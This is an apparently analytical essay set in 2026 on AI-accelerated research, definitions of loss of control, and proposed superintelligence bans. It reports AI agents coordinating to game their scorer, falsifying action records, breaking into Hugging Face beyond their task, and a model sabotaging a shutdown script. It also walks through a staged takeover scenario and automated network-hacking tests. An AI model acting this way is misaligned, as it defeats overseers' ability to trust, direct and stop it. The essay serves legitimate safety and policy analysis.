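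In November, Naam added that from June to October, the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's time horizons had implied. One possible answer is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic has published much less about its own work. Naam calls this limited disclosure irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and that seems fair. If Anthropic wants governments and the public to act on its warnings, it has to show them more of the evidence.

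Some older criticism now looks weaker. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that there had been no instance of the process Good described and no bend in the trend of AI progress. But he calculated his "observed" trend from the growth of computing power and a standard formula for how performance depends on it, so it could not have shown a bend caused by AI-driven research. As evidence that returns were falling, he also noted that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Gains on any exam marked out of 100 have to shrink as scores approach 100.

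El Louadi's stricter claim has held up better. He said no system had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people, and METR's findings do not contradict that.

### Salvaggio on what the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that "recursive self-improvement" describes what is happening. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is supposed to be, since a model does not rewrite itself as a whole. Developers replace particular human judgments with automatic signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, and each signal works only for its own kind of task.

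Salvaggio accepts that training on checkable answers has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but argues that this does not mean they are improving at the other things research requires. Agents that share the same training may also keep producing the same ideas, which he compares to microphone feedback.

His best evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, supplied the questions behind their unpublished work. AI agents tried to answer them without seeing the papers, which meant designing the experiments, running them and interpreting the results. The researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could set up the machinery for the experiments but did badly at almost everything else. They made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that were obviously failing.

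Smith recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Patel argues that AI research is much like mathematics, where models went from making mistakes in simple sums to beating the best people within a few years. Researchers can check an idea for training models too, by training a model and measuring the result. He thinks progress often comes from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, both of which suit AI. Salvaggio quotes him as expecting AI to match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

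Patel is right that the end product of AI research is easier to check than that of most sciences. But checking a large model can take weeks and be very expensive, whereas a computer can check a proof in far less time. Researchers therefore have to choose which few ideas to try, and the agents in the experiment failed at this kind of choice. METR's November tests suggest that newer models have a similar weakness, since its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. This supports Salvaggio's view of current models, though models have overcome similar weaknesses before.

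His question about the "self" also has a fairly clear answer in METR's case. The thing that improves itself is Anthropic, including its employees, chips and models. People can choose the questions and abandon the failures while AI does much of the rest, so the company can speed up a lot even though the agents perform poorly on their own. The model with r instead describes a population of AI researchers that needs no people, so measurements of the company are only indirect evidence about what such a population would do.

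This difference matters for control because people can slow the loop by withholding their judgment only while the loop needs it. After that, they would have to stop the loop in some other way, such as turning off the computers.

### From faster research to loss of control

These measurements are relevant to loss of control mainly because of timing, and they do not show whether Anthropic's models obey. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The reasoning is that people lose control if capabilities improve faster than the methods for testing and directing them.

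This argument does not require an intelligence explosion. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerates further, and says that "we can't handle that". If a company needs six months to test a new kind of model and a new one arrives every four months, its testing falls further behind with each model.

Testing this would require comparing the speed of two kinds of work, and METR's estimate covers only one of them. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

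## The Hugging Face break-in and the step from capability to loss of control

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered how fast models improve but not whether they stay within the limits people set for them. In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI went far outside those limits. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it far more severe than any earlier publicly known incident of this kind. Forecasts of uncontrollable superintelligence need an argument linking ability to loss of control, and this event is the best evidence so far on what that argument must include.

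### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents did next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give roughly this sequence:

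- **July 8:** An agent that could not solve its task set up an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and they soon found a way to produce the hidden string for any task without doing the task.
- **July 9:** Agents organized joint projects to fool the program that scored them. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments over the following days.
- **July 10 and 11:** Agents found a way into Hugging Face, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join the attack.
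- **July 12:** The attack subsided. Many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators, and the break-in had yielded little that helped with the scorer.

By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Cotra had expected to find that they wanted to steal the answers, but the agents already had them. Judging by the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, they wrongly expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They also recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined anyway.

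Some agents ended their runs early, and so failed their tasks, to get information about the scorer for the others. Others worked on falsifying their records. In about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another, though only in small tests. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which they expected to read the same records, and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

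The investigators took no payment, but they had agreed on the scope with OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from the report. They examined about 1,300 records, almost all from July 7 to 13, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a later incident, on July 19, in which five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

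OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (November 2026). People disagree about what it was a warning of.

### Newport on reckless experiments

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the break-in was a warning about OpenAI. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he points out that millions of software developers use AI agents every day with few problems. In his account, OpenAI took this fairly common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many agents with poor containment, because it badly wanted a good score on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes.

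Newport doesn't think any of this is a step towards superintelligence. He says nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But he thinks belief in superintelligence contributed to the harm, because people who think they are in a race for humanity's future care less about the damage they do.

In July, before the investigators had published anything, Riemer and Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney reached a similar conclusion in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. They blame a gross failure of security governance at OpenAI and say that talk of agents "going rogue" excuses the company's engineering. They also argue that the model learned nothing from the attack, since it was identical before and after, and that AI systems act only on goals people give them.

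The later findings fit these last two points badly. The model's internal settings did not change, but the agents kept a shared record, and those that arrived on July 11 started from what others had worked out since July 8. A research group learns in much the same way, without its members' brains improving. As for goals, OpenAI had told each agent to complete its own task, and nobody had told the agents to sacrifice their tasks to help others cheat.

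Newport's main charge holds up. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other, and it is hard to see a good reason. But Newport's comparison with experimental cars, which may crash, leaves out that the AI agents found one another, divided up the work and together went somewhere none of them had been sent. The technology was also less ordinary than he suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent".

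If Newport is right, the break-in is not evidence that greater intelligence leads to loss of control, because a careful company could have run the same agents safely. But he has shown only that the break-in required carelessness. It may also have required capable agents, since safeguards that contain a weak agent may not contain a strong one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

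One could test this by giving older models the same impossible tasks with the same weak containment. If they gave up, that would mean ability affected whether the models attempted an attack. If they also organized an attack but failed, ability would have affected only whether it succeeded.

### Control problems below superintelligence

On another reading, the break-in was a real failure of control, and it is important because it needed so little intelligence. The agents, which were not superintelligent, were good at hacking but misunderstood how their test was scored, and they attacked another company because of that mistake.

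*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) would lead one to expect this. It argues that people can have inadequate control of an AI system that does not surpass humans in every field, if the system runs on a large enough scale or can affect important decisions. Control depends on whether people can tell what the system can do, notice a dangerous process and intervene in time.

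In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) distinguishes an agent's intelligence, meaning how well it picks which ideas to test, from its knowledge and its control. Here "control" means the set of actions the agent itself can carry out. An agent with a great deal of control can have large effects without much intelligence, while even a highly intelligent agent has almost no effect if it cannot act or communicate.

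Luuk also calculates how much intelligence helps. Suppose an agent picks the best available idea with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, then:

chance of picking a useful idea = β + (1 − β) × r

If a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one has a β of 0.1, their chances of finding a useful idea are 95% and 55% when half the ideas are useful. The superintelligent agent therefore finds useful ideas 1.7 times as fast. It is 4.8 times as fast when one idea in ten is useful, and 8.3 times as fast when one in a hundred is. Its advantage can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

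This ceiling depends on the choice of β, which nobody has measured for people. If the ordinary agent had a β of 0.01, the ceiling would be 90. The model also gives both agents the same ideas to choose from, though one might expect a more intelligent agent to have better ones. So Luuk's figures do not establish that superintelligence would bring only a modest advantage.

Luuk's simulations are more useful for comparing environments. Even an agent that always chose the best idea took 902 units of time when tests were slow, as they are in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as they are on a computer. Making agents wait for authorization at certain steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage on fast tests from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk concludes that people should restrict what agents can do and what they can find out, rather than focus on how intelligent they are. He acknowledges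 that these protections are weaker where everything happens on computers. The Hugging Face attack happened entirely on computers and went from first access to deep access in about a day.

If this second reading is right and control can fail without superintelligence, people who warn about AI don't need to define superintelligence to be taken seriously. But they can't cite the break-in as a case of superior intelligence defeating human control. It supports a claim about hacking ability, numbers, access and a willingness to break rules.

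### Cotra's route from the break-in to a takeover

Cotra is much more alarmed. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents editing a test or looking up an answer, whereas in July over a thousand agents worked together for days.

This percentage isn't measured on any scale. Cotra lists what has increased, including the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. We can count agents, but there is no unit of ambition, and nobody knows how much of any of these a takeover would take. "Halfway" is her impression, as she seems to acknowledge by using the word "feels".

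Her account of what might happen next is more useful, because each step is something people could look for:

1. Agents secretly keep themselves running on an AI company's computers. Cotra thinks the best agents will probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.
2. They draw in newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems that would detect them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the hidden group controls how it develops AI.
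4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems, and the group can seize power by force.

Cotra notes that the July agents were not trying hard to be stealthy or to plan for the long term. She thinks they could easily have done so if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of the scorer. In that case, people might never have received the warning.

Her argument proceeds in steps, while most in this debate go straight from "more intelligent" to "in charge". But the evidence is weaker for the later steps. The events of July bear directly on the first step and to some extent on the second, since the agents recruited newcomers and tampered with records. The third and fourth depend on what companies and governments decide to do. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own argument, because evidence for one does not automatically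 support the others.

Someone who finds each of the four steps plausible may still overestimate the chance that all four happen. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 6%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and even a 6% chance of losing everything would be reason enough for alarm.

### Definitions of loss of control

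Whether people lost control in July depends on the definition of "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group Apollo Research, compared definitions from many sources and found no agreed one. Their sources included a RAND report on emergency preparedness, a policy document called the Gladstone Action Plan, and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They paid most attention to the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers and the *International AI Safety Report*, because each resulted from a long consultation.

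The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced this with a condition about cost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU wording, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

| Source | What loss of control means, in brief | Did it happen in July? |
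|---|---|---|
| International report, 2026 | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| International report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguable |
| RAND | Oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Arguable |
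| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI does any one of several things, such as exceeding its intended scope or subverting oversight | Yes |
| Gladstone Action Plan | AI becomes so capable that it escapes all efforts to contain its impact | No |

The agents operated outside OpenAI's control for several days, but their runs ended, and nobody has reported that stopping them was extremely costly. OpenAI had lost the ability to direct the agents, but there is no evidence that it had lost the ability to shut them down. The event meets the EU definition if the word "or" in it means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough.

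*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it is narrow, and says this limits the term to cases that pose a catastrophic or existential risk. The wording doesn't quite do that, because it depends on how hard it is to recover control rather than how much harm occurs. A fairly harmless AI program that copied itself to millions of computers and proved impossible to remove would meet the definition, while an AI that caused a deadly power cut and was then easy to switch off would not.

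Stix and colleagues propose placing events on two axes, severity and persistence, and dividing them into three groups. "Deviation" covers harm that is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can stop only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent disasters such as human extinction. The July break-in looks like a deviation, unless it did far more damage than anyone has reported. This scale avoids an all-or-nothing argument, although its axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units.

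Other industries use "loss of control" for much smaller failures. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, even if the pilot recovers a few seconds later. By that standard, OpenAI clearly lost control. Aviation authorities investigate such events even when there is no crash, and AI companies would be wise to do the same.

Some definitions also use wording that settles a question that should be left open. Stix and colleagues found that some authors refer to superintelligence when they describe loss of control, while Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If loss of control has to involve superintelligence, no event before superintelligence could count as evidence about loss of control. The Gladstone definition similarly makes capability the cause of the escape, so it would exclude an AI that escaped because of a person's security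 mistake.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The 2026 international report contains a better basis for a linking argument. It says that loss of control would take three things:

- **Capability:** the AI system is able to undermine human control.
- **Propensity:** it tends to use that ability in ways that lead to a loss of control.
- **Opportunity:** people run it somewhere with enough access to do harm.

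The report lists a system's ability to deceive, persuade, evade oversight, act autonomously, copy itself, work out what people believe, and use information about its own situation. It does not list general intelligence. According to a note, the definitions concern only a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness. They are therefore operational definitions, or at least the beginnings of them, though somebody still has to design the tests. The report says experts disagree about which capabilities a loss of control would require, and at what level.

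The July agents had some of these abilities and the propensity to use them, and OpenAI gave them the opportunity. They worked autonomously for days and persuaded one another to take risks. They partly falsified records but did not manage to rewrite the original ones in the period examined. They knew they were in a test but misunderstood the scoring. Wijk and colleagues do not report that any agent copied itself to outside computers.

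The report came out in February 2026, and parts of it were soon out of date. It said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months later, the agents on the message board kept projects going for longer than many individual agents lasted by passing their work on to other agents. A test of one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

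### Humans and gorillas

A more popular argument includes none of these conditions. Brock recounts that Nick Bostrom told NPR in 2015 that humans have power over other animals because of their intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than us "also could be very powerful relative to us". Bostrom gave the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends on what humans do.

Brock objects that the animal comparison specifies no capacity and no route to power. He wants interviewers to ask which of the animal's properties the speaker is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. He says people who make the comparison usually go from being better at a task to being smarter in general, and then to being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing. These are separate claims, and the word "smarter" obscures the steps between them. Part of the problem is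 the shift between two senses of intelligence that Müller and Cannon criticized.

Gorillas came to depend on human decisions without any declaration of war, and without either species having a definition of intelligence. The comparison shows that this kind of dependence is possible in principle.

But it is not clear that intelligence alone explains the result. A hundred thousand years ago, people had brains about as large as ours, yet the survival of gorillas did not depend on humans. Since then, humans have accumulated knowledge, built tools and organized themselves in enormous numbers. A gorilla is still dangerous to a lone, unarmed person. Luuk makes a related point with Archimedes, whose exceptional intelligence could not make up for knowledge that nobody yet had.

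We also have advantages over AI that gorillas did not have over humans. We design AI systems, test them before release, and can read a record of their reasoning. However, the July agents tampered with some of their records, and OpenAI's isolation failed.

The break-in suggests a way to repair the comparison. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Cooperation and shared knowledge also gave humans much of their power over gorillas. One can test the claim that AI agents could come to cooperate on a scale that people can't supervise, because it is about a specific capacity: one can count the agents and measure what they achieve together. The claim would still need a route from such cooperation to power over people who resist, such as the one Cotra describes.

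### Britain's test of hacking ability

A result from December 2026 is an example of a more specific link. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network.

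Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from a security firm and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike earlier networks in the series, it has no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the computers in the research department, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

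| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

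This supplies most of what the gorilla comparison lacks. AISI names an ability, breaking into a well-defended network unaided, and a test of it that nobody could pass by accident. It also says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Readers can dispute any of these claims without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

AISI is candid about the limits. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

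- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems watching for an attack and responding to it.
- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
- One important Windows defence was off, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

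Most of these make the models look more dangerous than they would be against a real company, though real networks also contain old and forgotten systems that make attacks easier. AISI adds that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is strong evidence that its success rate on this network is high. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. But all twelve runs were on the same network, with the same configuration error, so they are weaker evidence about its success rate on other networks.

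The test covers only the first of the international report's three conditions for loss of control. The models were following AISI's instructions when they broke in. The July agents showed the propensity, but most of them ran on a different model, so the two results should not be combined as if one system had produced both. A model that fails such a test may still be unsafe, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy but played a small part in the attack on Hugging Face.

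The test had no defenders, which matters most here because control depends partly on how people respond. AISI could repeat the test with a security team on duty and measure how long the team takes to notice the intruder and shut it out. If GPT-6.2 Astra needs 15 hours to complete the attack and a good team needs one hour to stop it, the team keeps control even though the attacker is very capable. The same team would lose control if the next model needed only half an hour. AISI could establish this without deciding how much more intelligent the next model was.

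## Definitions of superintelligence in laws and contracts

AISI tested hacking without needing a definition of intelligence, but lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence do need to define it, because people have to be able to tell whether they are breaking the law. In Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let Oklahoma enforce a law that used the phrase "current rate of per diem wages", because "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The term "superintelligence" is much less clear than that phrase.

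### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill is one of the few attempts to criminalize superintelligence. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

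Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence has two parts, and a system that meets either one qualifies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from three weeks before the bill, describes the first part as covering systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, which could include many models already on sale. The bill they introduced seems narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

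A court could at least apply "most" by counting domains, but the result would depend on how the domains are divided. Suppose a model beats people in three of ten domains, namely mathematics, programming and translation. If an expert witness splits mathematics into ten branches and programming into ten languages, the same model beats people in 21 of 28 domains, and its developer may go to prison. The court would also have to decide which humans to compare the model with, since a model can know more law than the average adult and less than a good lawyer.

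The second half of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly, because a tester cannot let a model try to disempower humanity. A prosecutor would again need a linking argument, this time from smaller abilities to the ability to disempower humanity, and the definition depends on somebody being able to supply it.

### Precursor traits in current models

The bill also bans systems that have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of them, even inside a company. Reason describes two of the six, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes three more.

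| Trait | Evidence from a current model | Does the model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic's models do part of its research and have probably helped to double its pace | Depends on "automate" and "greatly" |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest test network in 12 of 12 completed runs | Yes |
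| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule out such help from Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 is far more capable | Probably, but the answer depends on the comparison |
| Deceiving humans | GPT-6.2 Astra, like any chatbot, can write a believable lie | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | GPT-6.2 Astra built its own tools during AISI's test | Yes, if tools count as functions |

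The research trait is the hardest to apply. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If that work took no time and people did the other 74% as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Whether this is "greatly" faster is a subjective judgment. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast is a stronger case, because AI also helps with the work that people supervise more closely.

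Reason argues that "automate" needs no adverb, so speed does not matter. But the bill refers to automating "the process" of research, and a court could take that to mean all of it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that automating tasks does not automate the process, let alone start an intelligence explosion, and that delegating a task is not the same as automating it. In the chart he uses to argue this, the share of Anthropic's work at the highest level of automation was still 0%.

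"Uplift" has to be measured against a baseline, because even a chemistry textbook gives some uplift to anyone who wants to make a poison. To measure what a model adds, researchers can ask one group of volunteers to plan a harmless but similar procedure with the model's help, and another group to plan it with only the internet. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points. A law would still have to set a limit on uplift.

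Deception as a criterion has the opposite problem, because almost every language model meets it. In a test before its 2023 release, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. A model that can write a detective story or play poker can deceive people, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to deceive without losing the others.

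*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a dangerous ability. This ability is fairly easy to test. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 that a shutdown was coming and that it should allow it, and the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Here too, a law needs a numerical threshold. It could treat sabotage in one run out of a hundred as proof of the ability, or require a developer to show that the rate is below one in a million, which would take millions of runs.

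### Whether the bill bans today's AI

Reason objects mainly that the bill would criminalize the AI that leading companies have already built. It quotes the sponsors' press release from the day they introduced the bill, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

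The objection looks correct. The argument over "automate" hardly matters, because one trait is enough and the Astra models plainly have the hacking one.

Casar had partly anticipated the complaint. When he unveiled the bill in September, he said it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reports. His assurance holds for a small program that reads X-rays, but not for a general-purpose model with one of the traits. Sanders and Casar give a better answer in their summary, which says the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". A company might then keep a model after removing its ability to hack. But training a model to refuse requests does not remove the ability, and AISI ran its test with the refusals turned off.

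The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. Sanders pointed to the Hugging Face break-in when he announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and Casar said that Congress should immediately ban systems "too powerful to control". Someone who believes that the best current models are already that powerful will want a law that covers them. That position is coherent, but such a law would ban existing AI, while the bill's title suggests a ban on something that does not exist yet.

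Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, favors strict regulation but opposes a permanent ban. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When asked how that would work, he referred to the original bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term once and doesn't define it.

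### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this call in a draft bill on data centers.

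| Definition | Whom the system must beat | At what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Sponsors' summary, September 3, 2026 | Humans, unspecified | A broad range of tasks | Matching them is enough |
| Bill as introduced, September 2026 | Humans, unspecified | Most domains or tasks | Any margin |

Today's best models do not meet the definition in the first row, because some people, such as METR's staff, still design tests of AI better than the models do. The models easily meet the second, and people could argue for years about whether they meet the third.

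The Statement's definition is close to Good's and has the same advantage that one can apply it by comparing performances, without a scale. But it is hard to use in a law meant to prevent people from building superintelligence, as the signatories want, because nobody can compare a machine with all humans until the machine exists. A ban on development has to apply to something observable earlier, which is presumably why Sanders and Casar added precursors. The Statement can leave this problem to others because it is a petition and has no legal force.

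A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would start with a federal testing program. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence" or escape human control, and propose options for oversight. This postpones the hard choices, but it would give a later Congress some evidence on which to base a definition.

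### A hundred billion dollars or a panel of experts

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence, because a great deal of money depended on it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for access to OpenAI's technology, but its rights were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", but two companies with opposite interests could dispute almost every word of that definition.

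The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a more specific definition of AGI. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

A profit threshold is the most operational definition in this debate, because dollars have equal units and a true zero, and accountants know how to count them. But profit is a very poor measure of intelligence. Apple made more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones. A company with a brilliant machine might make nothing if three competitors had equally good machines and drove prices down to cost. The reported test was also whether the systems *could* generate the profits, so someone would still have had to make a forecast.

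But whether a test is valid depends on its use, and this one was meant to decide when early investors had received enough that OpenAI could stop sharing its technology. Profit is a sensible measure of that. It would be a mistake to read the profit figure as a discovery about AI, as some commentators did when the report came out.

In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement. They announced in "The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership" that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would run to 2032 regardless.

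The panel measures expert agreement. The announcement included no test for it to apply, so under the contract AGI was whatever the panel verified, much as Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test. Courts regularly work with this sort of definition. No statute lists everything that counts as careless driving, so a jury decides whether a reasonable person would have driven that way. But jurors can draw on their own experience of driving, while no expert has experience of AGI. The companies could have checked the method by having two separate panels judge the same systems. If the panels often disagreed, the result would depend mainly on who was on them.

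The companies set expiry dates of 2030 and 2032, which reduced how much depended on the definition. This suggests that neither wanted to rely on it too heavily.

### Thresholds based on training computation

Regulators have mostly counted the arithmetic operations used to train a model instead of defining intelligence. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risks, and Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would start at the same threshold.

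A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance by multiplying the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens of training text, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 100,000 chips about a month, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. A project of that size is hard to hide, and nobody has to judge how intelligent the model is to apply the threshold.

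Computation is only one cause of ability, however. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

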